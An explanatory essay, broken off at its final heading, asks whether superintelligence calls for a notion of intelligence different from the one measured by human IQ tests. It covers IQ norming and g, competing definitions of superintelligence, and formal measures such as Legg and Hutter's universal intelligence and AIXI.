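# Does superintelligence require a different notion of intelligence from the one used for human minds?

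## What human intelligence tests measure, and what the question asks

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds across virtually all cognitive domains. The idea borrows its notion of intelligence from psychologists, who developed it for the narrower purpose of comparing people with one another and have used it that way for more than a century. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether the notion still means anything when applied to a machine that works quite differently from a person and outperforms every person. Much of the disagreement stems from the question of what human intelligence tests measure.

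### How an IQ test turns answers into a number

The best-known intelligence test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose fifth edition, the WAIS-5, came out in August 2024. Seven of its 20 subtests make up the full-scale IQ. In these seven, the test-taker explains what words mean (Vocabulary), says what two things have in common (Similarities), rebuilds patterns out of blocks (Block Design), finds the missing piece of a visual pattern (Matrix Reasoning), balances pictured scales (Figure Weights), puts spoken digits in order (Digit Sequencing) and copies symbols under a time limit (Coding).

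All this produces raw points, which mean very little until they are compared with other people's. So the publisher first gives the test to a sample of the population, called the reference group. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes the group for the WAIS-5, which was 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, tested between February 2023 and January 2024. There were 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that, and the mix of sex, ethnicity, education and region closely matched the US census. The publisher uses their results to make tables that convert raw points on each subtest into a scaled score for each age band, and the sum of the scaled scores into an IQ. The tables set the average IQ for every age to 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread, to 15. On a bell curve with those values,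 about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2% score above 130.

A scaled score on the children's version, the WISC-V, shows where a child ranks among children of the same age. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a technical report from the test's publisher, Pearson, contains the upper end of the tables for converting raw points, covering scaled scores from 18 to 28. On the Vocabulary subtest, a child who has just turned six gets a scaled score of 19 for 31 or 32 raw points, while a child who has just turned nine needs 40 or 41. The older child gets the same scaled score despite doing better on the same subtest.

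An IQ is therefore a norm-referenced score, which means it expresses a person's rank within a tested population as a number. It converts directly into a percentile. Pearson's *WISC-V Interpretive Report* gives the example of a child at the 92nd percentile for verbal comprehension, which means she did as well as or better than about 92% of children her age.

The same answers on an intelligence test can produce different scores, depending on the reference group. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, scored the adults in the WAIS-5 sample by the norms for people aged 25 to 34. Those aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8. By the norms for their own age, the same people average about 100, because the publisher sets the norms to produce that average.

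Norms also become outdated. Americans' scores on these tests rose by about three IQ points a decade for most of a century, a trend that psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who drew attention to it. Anyone who takes an old test is therefore compared with a lower-scoring group and gets an inflated score. This can matter in death penalty cases, because the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002. Courts have typically corrected defendants' IQs for the age of the norms, at 0.3 points a year. But when Winter, Trudel and Kaufman compared people's scores on the WAIS-5 and on older Wechsler tests, they found a rise of only 1.2 points a decade. Their samples were small (186 and 98 people). If they are right, someone who took the previous adult edition in 2023 got a score about two points too high, but the customary correction would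 subtract nearly five.

None of this makes IQ a bad measure. The WAIS-5 is very consistent, and people who take it twice get nearly the same result. The mistake is to read the rank as an amount. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, points out that the scale has no zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person with 70. He likens it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. The step from topaz to corundum roughly doubles the hardness, and the step from corundum to diamond multiplies it by about four. Brock also takes up Joel Michell's 1997 argument that psychologists assigned numbers to attributes without first testing whether those attributes come in amounts that add up, which is a scientific question in its own right.

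However, the comparison with minerals also shows that a ranking can reflect a real quantity. Anyone who knows that diamond is four times as hard as corundum must be relying on some other measure of hardness, because a ranking gives only the order.

### Where the scale runs out of people

The problem becomes acute at the top of the scale. An IQ of 200 is (200 − 100) / 15 = 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. In *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean*, the psychologist Warne calculates that about one person in 76 billion scores that high on a normal curve. Seventy-six billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive.

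Test data become sparse well below an IQ of 200. Raiford and colleagues report that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the WISC-V sample scored 150 or higher on any of the test's composites. On the bell curve, one child in 20 million would have a full-scale IQ of 180 or more, so a publisher could not expect to find one in a sample of ordinary size. Pearson, the test's publisher, extended its score tables to 210 at the request of an association for gifted children. It checked the extended tables on 108 highly gifted children, among whom the highest full-scale IQ was 162.

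The famous IQ scores above 200 come from a formula that modern tests no longer use. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twenty-year-old had an IQ of 200. Such children exist but are very rare. Marilyn vos Savant, whom Guinness once listed as having the highest IQ on record, got her score of 228 this way, from a mental age of 22 years and 10 months at the age of ten.

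An IQ score ranks someone against a human population, so an IQ of 300 would rank a machine within a population that has never existed and never will. Giving the machine the test would not help, because a perfect performance earns only the highest score the test can give, and two machines of very different ability could both earn it.

A doctor can give a child's height as a percentile, but percentiles for children are no use for describing a giraffe. Those percentiles are based on measurements in centimetres, which can also measure a giraffe. The best candidate for a similar measure underlying IQ is the general factor, or g, which Charles Spearman identified statistically in 1904.

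### The general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had no obvious connection. Researchers have since found the same pattern in almost every kind of mental test and in many populations. Psychologists call these nearly always positive correlations the positive manifold.

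Spearman explained it by a single general ability, g, that enters into every test alongside something specific to that test. In its simplest form the model is

score on test *i* = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

where λᵢ, the loading, is how strongly test *i* depends on g, and sᵢ is everything peculiar to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is just the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis runs the reasoning backwards: it starts from the table of correlations and finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing it.

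According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single component, called g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's test scores. Krakauer cites evidence that g measured with one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with g measured with another, which is hard to explain by the quirks of particular puzzles. People with higher g also tend to do better at school and at work. Full-scale IQ is the usual estimate of g.

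Every figure in this calculation comes from differences between people. One person's scores alone yield no correlations. If all humans had exactly the same abilities, there would be no g to extract, however clever they were. So g describes how people vary, and to say that each person has g inside them is a further claim.

Psychologists have argued about that step ever since. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical factor, from theoretical g, the brain mechanism that produces it. Nobody has identified that mechanism. Spearman supposed it was a kind of mental energy, and later candidates include the speed of neural processing and a particular network of brain regions. If one of them is right, people do well on many tests because they have more g.

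But the same correlations can arise without a common cause. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them. In a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities help each other grow. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* gives the example of vocabulary and matrix reasoning, where progress in either benefits the other. After some years, children who are good at one will mostly be good at both.

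*A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to the results of 9- to 19-year-olds on another large test battery, modelling the tests as a network of direct links without g. The familiar groups of abilities still appeared, with working memory and the control of attention near the centre. This is good evidence that a model can describe the pattern without g, but it isn't evidence that g is unreal, because models with and without g can fit the same scores about equally well. More correlations of the same sort are unlikely to settle whether g is real.

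On the network view, McGrew and colleagues write, g resembles the horsepower of a car. Horsepower sums up what the fuel, ignition, cooling and other systems achieve together, and is not itself one of the car's parts. The analogy is good, but it doesn't show that g applies only to humans. Engineers can compare a steam engine with an electric motor in horsepower because work per second means the same thing for both. A summary measure can therefore apply to very different machines if it rests on a common unit. On the other hand, g could be a real cause in humans and still not apply to computers, as would happen if it turned out to be the speed of nerve signals.

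### The map of abilities below g

Most test designers now work from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human cognitive abilities into three levels. The top level is g. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving new problems), acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or scanning a picture for a detail. The WAIS-5 gives an overall IQ and a separate score for each of five broad abilities.

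The standard model of human intelligence has g at the top, but two of the three people it is named after, John Horn and John Carroll, disagreed about whether g is real. Horn held that it was a statistical abstraction and not a real ability. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, though he too allowed that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew, who knew both men, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock persuaded them to accept a shared name in 1999 for practical reasons, and that both soon regretted how it sounded.

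The same people can also score very differently on different broad abilities. In the ageing study by Winter and colleagues, adults aged 85 to 90 averaged 91.7 on verbal comprehension and 73.2 on processing speed, both by the norms for young adults. Their overall score averaged 77.8, which doesn't describe either ability well.

### Three answers

A language model is a program that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. They usually train it further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

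A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models, usually by the percentage of correct answers. Krakauer treats benchmarks as the AI counterpart of the mental tests people take.

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue goals, so a person, a crow and a chess program are all agents. In AI, the word often refers more narrowly to a language model with software tools and permission to carry out a long task by itself.

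One answer is that superintelligence doesn't require a different notion of intelligence, because it is more of the same thing. A superintelligent machine would rank above the cleverest human on the same scale, much as the cleverest human ranks above the average one. Brock finds this view in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has written of "linearly increasing intelligence", and in the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler. People who hold this view need to explain what the scale measures beyond the human range.

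A second answer is to keep the concept of intelligence but replace the tests. A mercury thermometer can't measure the temperature of molten iron, because mercury boils at about 357°C, but the iron has a temperature in the same sense as a bath does, and foundries measure it with other instruments. Perhaps superhuman intelligence is likewise the same property as human intelligence, measurable with different tests. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take a step in this direction in *A Definition of AGI*, which covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. They keep ten broad abilities from CHC theory and adapt the human tests to machines. Tests for anything well above the human level would need a unit that does not depend on how people score.

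The third answer is that superintelligence needs a different concept. This might be a narrower concept, such as skill at finding effective means to any given goal, or a set of concepts, one for each kind of ability, with no overall total.

These answers reflect two views, which *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls intelligence realism and intelligence pluralism. Realists hold that intelligence is one capacity, on which all systems can meaningfully be ranked. Pluralists hold that there are many such capacities and no common ranking. The paper treats the two views as ends of a continuum, and the old dispute about g as an earlier version of the same argument.

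The views and the answers do not correspond one to one. A realist will usually give the first or second answer, but could give the third if the human notion never captured the one capacity that matters. A pluralist has to reject the first answer, and can accept new tests only one ability at a time.

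## How superintelligence is defined, and compared with whom

Almost every definition of superintelligence compares a machine with people, but the definitions differ over which people it must outperform, on which tasks and by how much. A machine could therefore meet one definition and fall well short of another.

### Four definitions

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, was comparing the machine with each individual human, up to the cleverest, at every intellectual task humans do. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so an ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any engineer. The machine it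 designed could then design a better one, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. However, a machine that surpassed everyone only at designing machines could start the explosion just as well, even if it were hopeless at poetry and law.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the usual term. In his 2014 book of that name he defined it as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows a few exceptions, unlike Good's definition. "Humans" could mean typical humans or the best ones. Bostrom had been clearer in 1997, when he required a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in nearly every field, from social skills to scientific creativity. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* explains that the breadth of the 2014 definition rules out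 programs that excel only at something like chess. A person would also qualify if technology raised their intelligence far enough.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each human separately or all humans working together, who would be much harder to outperform.

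Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use the harder definition, under which a superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. They define a group's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated set of people from anywhere in the world could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of ideal size. They compare the machine with a group because one AI system may run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual.

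At a minimum, they require the machine to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The machine must also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less.

Good, Bostrom and the 2025 statement each describe the margin with a single adverb ("far", "greatly" or "significantly"). It would be hard to be more precise without a unit of intelligence, which IQ doesn't provide. Genewein and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting experts and years. Their test measures whether the machine wins and how quickly, but not how much more intelligent it is.

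Someone also has to decide which tasks count. Good's "all" doesn't specify which activities are intellectual, and it leaves out anything that no human does. Bostrom's phrase "of interest" doesn't specify whose interest. If a machine were superb at mathematics, engineering and military strategy but bad at comforting the bereaved, a general and a hospice nurse might disagree about whether comforting the bereaved is a domain of interest or an unimportant exception. The 2025 statement's "essentially all" also lets the reader choose the exceptions.

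Genewein and colleagues let human interests determine which tasks count, but their formal ideal is universal intelligence, a measure that two of them developed. It averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler ones more weight, so a mathematical rule selects the tasks. They don't apply the measure literally, and they allow that one could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest, which would again require human judgement about which tasks to include.

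### A machine that passes one definition and fails another

A machine that was somewhat better than the best human specialist in every field and worked a hundred times as fast would meet Good's definition and Bostrom's, because no individual would come close to it at anything. It would meet them even if it could do only one thing at a time and its owners had only one such machine.

The machine would lose to 20,000 experts on a job that divides well, such as developing a new airliner. In ten years it does about as much as one specialist would in 1,000 years, while the experts put in 200,000 years of work between them. Even if they lost 99% of that to meetings, misunderstandings and duplicated effort, they would have 2,000 years' worth left, twice the machine's total. The machine might still win on a problem that needs one long train of thought, such as proving a theorem, but it isn't a superintelligence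 by Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires it to win on virtually all tasks.

If its owners then buy enough computers to run 10,000 copies, the copies together do the equivalent of a million years of specialist work in one year. If they coordinate well, they meet the definition. The program has not changed, so by this definition a system can become superintelligent when its owners buy more hardware.

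The 10,000 copies could also meet Genewein and colleagues' definition but not Good's. Suppose they beat every group of experts at everything except writing jokes that make people laugh. Genewein and colleagues require them to win only at virtually all tasks, but Good's definition has no exceptions.

Genewein and colleagues also recognise a borderline case, a machine that reaches expert level in a broad set of fields but exceeds it in none. Such a machine would arguably be superintelligent too, since no person is an expert in everything. They place it between AGI and superintelligence as they define it.

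### Superintelligence in American law

Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence need a definition that officials can apply. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. The second criterion doesn't compare AI with people, so it might cover a program that could only design lethal viruses.

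The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Officials could test for each of these without first defining intelligence.

Six days later President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". He had argued that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the new term covers anything that already meets the federal definition of AI, meaning any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An email spam filter meets that definition. The order's use of the term doesn't compare AI with a reference group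 or set a margin by which AI must surpass one, so it shares little with the other definitions except the name.

The order also asked for a new definition to put before Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days to draft it, so it was due on 28 November. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the old statutory definition on 6 December. No draft had been reported by then, although Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

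### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A system could greatly exceed human performance in several ways. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking cakes faster, baking more of them or baking better ones. Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence along roughly these lines.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom gives the example of an emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, that runs 10,000 times as fast as the original. The outside world would seem almost frozen to it, and it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is about right, because four hours at that speed would give it 40,000 hours of thinking, or more than four and a half years without a break.

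A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best at tasks that divide into parts, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. Adding members often helps less than one might expect. Ten people searching the internet separately for a fact will find it only a little sooner than one person would, whereas one person who thinks and types ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time.

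Science may be a large example of the same thing. In the discussion below the guide, one reader argued, based on their own count, that significant discoveries per scientist had fallen at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the reader's figure.

EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". Such a system can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no better than humans at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. In 1993, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge similarly doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive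 at a human insight.

Only the quality form of superintelligence suggests a difference in kind, so it is the form that would need a different notion of intelligence, if any does. A mind that runs 10,000 times as fast as a human's still does what humans do, and the number has a plain meaning because speed has a unit and a zero. The same goes for the number of minds in a collective. Nobody knows how to multiply the quality of a mind, even by two, and IQ has the same problem beyond the human range.

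Bostrom argued that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do as it stands, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. It follows that ordinary human minds could also build a quality superintelligence given enough time, since a speed superintelligence is just a fast human-like mind.

### Whether human minds are already universal

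Some people go further and deny that any mind could differ from ours in kind. The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any being could understand.

The argument draws on Turing's 1936 discovery that a single machine following simple rules can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. This is why an old laptop can in principle run the same programs as a supercomputer. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the simple rules too, so they could work through by hand any program that a superintelligent machine runs. On this view, the machine can be ahead of us only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by using computers.

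Deutsch's conclusion that people are universal explainers is stronger than Turing's result, because someone can work through a program line by line without knowing what it is for. Deutsch also has to claim that people can create and understand any explanation, and mathematicians have proved nothing of that kind.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, similarly argued in 2025 that the brain is general in Turing's sense, and can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. They were replying to the argument that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered in our evolution, and only seems general to us because we can't see our own blind spots. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sets out that argument at length. Yann LeCun, a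 pioneer of neural networks, co-wrote the paper.

Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that this is true of brains, but they grant it in their main reply. They argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite.

For example, a panel of 40 switches might have a rule that gives a yes or no for every setting. If the rule has no pattern, the only way to know it is to have the complete list of 2⁴⁰ answers, about 1.1 trillion. A person reading one answer a second would need about 35,000 years to finish the list, while a laptop can store it in about 137 gigabytes and find any answer at once. In principle both could do the task, but in practice only the laptop can.

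However, a list of answers for every setting of 100 switches would have about 10³⁰ entries, more than any computer could store. A superintelligence would also be confined to a minute fraction of all possible problems, so we can't infer from the size of the whole space how far ahead of us it could be. Most of that space consists of patternless lists that nobody wants. The rejoinder works only if some problems that matter to someone are beyond human limits but within a machine's.

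Goldfeder and colleagues point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play far better. A defender of universality can reply that Carlsen could play the computer's moves by working through its program on paper, but he would lose any timed game that way. A strong chess program can examine a million positions in about a second, while Carlsen, at one position a minute, would need almost two years without sleep.

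Two minds can also differ in the methods they use, as well as in speed and memory. Sorting a million names by comparing every name with every other takes about 500 billion comparisons. A better method, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, needs about 20 million, so the same computer finishes roughly 25,000 times sooner. Turing's result covers which problems a machine can eventually solve, but it doesn't cover how good a method anyone will find.

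People can learn the better method once someone has found it. They might be able to learn every method a superintelligence came up with, or some might be too long or too strange for anyone to take in. Turing's result can't settle which is true. It does count against the idea of a mind whose computations humans could never reproduce, even with unlimited time, but not against quality superintelligence as Bostrom described it, because his definition concerns what humans can do in practice.

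### Why the human bar moves

People get better at intellectual tasks as they acquire better tools and schooling. A machine that multiplied ten-digit numbers instantly would have outperformed everyone in 1900, but it would have no advantage today over a person with a pocket calculator. Any definition that compares superintelligence with humans therefore has to specify which tools the humans may use.

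The difficulty is worst when the tools include AI. Genewein and colleagues give the extreme case, in which people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task. If that counted as human performance, no machine could ever qualify as superintelligent.

This is why they allow their experts only the technology, textbooks and education of 2010. They judge that ten years would not be enough for such a group to build a superintelligence first. TheLLM record supports this judgment, since real AI researchers started from the same technology, and their best-known result ten years later was GPT-3, a language model well short of AGI.

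Publishers of IQ tests do something similar when they set their norms by testing a group of people in particular years. But nobody can isolate tens of thousands of experts for a decade with 2010 computers, so anyone who applied this definition would have to estimate how the experts would do. The best guide might be what large research fields and companies achieved over ten years with roughly that technology.

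Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that needs no fixed date, which they call "human obsolescence". A system would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as with a large group of humans. They decided against this definition partly because it could be much harder to meet, since people using AI might keep contributing long after machines had overtaken unaided experts. They also thought it would mislead, because even a system that needed no help with its thinking would need people to put it to uses they find worthwhile.

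Using a fixed date also has a drawback. A machine that easily beats the experts of 2010 might be no match for the experts of 2035, who will have powerful AI systems of their own. Tracking the progress of machines requires a fixed standard, but judging whether people could keep such a machine under control requires comparing it with the people of the day and whatever tools they have.

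## Formal measures that aim to apply to any agent

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence mathematically, without referring to humans. If they succeeded, a superintelligence would be an agent with a very high score on their measure, and nobody would need to decide which humans it had to beat or what tools those humans could use. The best-known attempt is universal intelligence, the formal ideal behind Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence.

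Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed their measure because they thought IQ would not work for machines. An IQ ranks someone within a group, but some machines might perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and each new generation of computers would change the group. They wanted a measure that could be applied to a person, a dog, a fly or a robot without comparing it to a group. They condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one sentence, then expressed each part of it mathematically: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

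### From a sentence to a formula

In this framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, and the environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player will eventually notice and switch.

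Rewards let a tester set a goal without using language, as treats do in training a dog. The agent can be anything that chooses its actions in response to what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons. The agent's score doesn't depend on how it works inside.

V is the total reward an agent can expect to collect in an environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

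Legg and Hutter cover "a wide range of environments" by including every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so a plain average is impossible and some must count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments.

The idea of giving more weight to simple environments comes partly from intelligence tests. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. However, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, and test designers mark that answer correct. Philosophers call this preference for simple explanations Occam's razor, and the weighting rewards agents that follow it.

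Simplicity then needs a measure of its own. The Kolmogorov complexity of something, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros is very long but has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a high K, since it has no pattern for a program to exploit. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, which is therefore 2 to the power −K. The full measure is

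Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for all the environments. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score can't exceed 1 either.

Legg and Hutter applied the formula to several agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, a fairly complex environment that the formula gives little weight. A crude program that records which action has yielded the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment. Its score rises if it remembers the last two steps, and rises further if it also plans two steps ahead. Planning helps in their playground slide environment, for example, where an agent gets a small reward for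 resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a much larger reward for sliding down. An agent that looks only one step ahead will climb only by accident, because resting brings more immediate reward.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments that fit what it has seen and gives the simpler ones more weight. It works out how much reward each course of action would bring in each of these environments, then takes the first step of the course with the highest weighted average reward. In the coin game, it would begin by considering fair coins, biased coins, coins that alternate and infinitely many stranger possibilities. As the results came in, it would drop or give less weight to those that fit them poorly.

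No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even if one could, the calculation would take far too long. Legg and Hutter use AIXI as an upper limit and as their example of a "super intelligent agent", so intelligence in this theory has a maximum that doesn't depend on how well humans do.

AIXI would still perform worse than many lesser agents on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, where passengers should prefer an ordinary self-driving system to AIXI. AIXI starts with no knowledge of our world and would have to learn about roads by trial and error, while the ordinary system has that knowledge from the start. The ordinary system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

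### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the first and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.5 in each. Their scores are

specialist: (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) + (1/8 × 0) = 0.5

generalist: (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.5) + (1/8 × 0.5) = 0.4375

The specialist wins, although it is useless in two of the three environments. Reversing the weights, so that the first environment gets 1/8 and the third gets 1/2, lowers the specialist's score to 0.125 and leaves the generalist's at 0.4375, even though the agents themselves are the same.

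The weights can shift like this because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A chess program takes thousands of bits in most languages, but only a few in a language with a built-in command for chess. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a reference machine, a particular idealised computer whose language determines the length of every program.

Mathematicians have a partial answer to this, which is that any such computer can imitate any other with a translating program. Changing the reference machine therefore changes K by at most the length of the translator. A few extra bits hardly matter for very long programs, but a difference of 20 bits in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for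 highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

Hibbard (2008) proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that without some such restriction the effect has no limit. He took an arbitrary environment and designed a reference machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1". On this machine, the programs for all other environments must begin with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment gets a weight of 1/2, and the others together get as little as the designer likes. If the designer chooses noughts and crosses, a program that plays it perfectly and can do nothing else will have almost the highest possible score.

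Even AIXI can perform badly because it also needs a reference machine, which it uses to judge which explanations are simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a reference machine that makes AIXI almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will lead to "hell", an environment where the reward is zero forever. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as it brings a little reward, and never discovers that the belief is false, because it would have to depart from the routine to find out. For example, if the task is to predict a series of zeros and ones and the routine gets only every third digit right, AIXI does worse than random guessing, which gets about half of them right.

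On an ordinary reference machine, an AIXI of this kind can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable behavior, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

They describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and most sensible reference machines might produce similar scores for most agents. But nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but proved that his method gives no answer. Another idea is to accept only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

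### Why some tasks have to count for more

A measure that weights every environment equally gives all agents the same score. The No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, shows that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

Hibbard proved a version of this for intelligence. He considered environments that have a finite number of states and never repeat a state, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. Every agent then has the same measured intelligence, even one that acts at random.

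Suppose a red button either pays out or doesn't on each of three days, and it pays on Monday and Tuesday. Two of the possible payment schedules fit this record, one in which it pays on Wednesday and one in which it doesn't. If they have equal weight, the first two days are no guide to the third, and an agent gains nothing by learning from them. Learning helps only when the past is a guide to the future, which it isn't in most of the environments in a complete list.

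The theorem doesn't refute universal intelligence because, as Legg and Hutter told critics who thought it did, their measure doesn't weight all environments equally. But it does mean one agent can be more intelligent than another only given some assumption about which environments matter. The results about reference machines show that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't supply that assumption by itself.

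The obvious remedy is to choose environments that resemble the world we live in or the tasks we care about. Hibbard suggested writing them in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, because numbers describe our physical world well, and setting a minimum program length so that a few tiny programs don't dominate the score. This makes the measure depend on humans again, although it was meant to be independent of them. The restriction to tasks of human interest that Genewein and colleagues considered has the same effect.

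This dependence is weaker than the one in an IQ. People can choose the tasks in an intelligence test without limiting how high a machine can score, though their choice may decide which of two machines scores higher. Similarly, people chose 100 metres as a standard sprint distance, but they can time a cheetah over it in seconds, and its time can be far better than any human's. The choice of distance still decides which animal counts as faster, because a cheetah beats a horse over 100 metres but would lose to it over 50 kilometres.

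### People against a simple program

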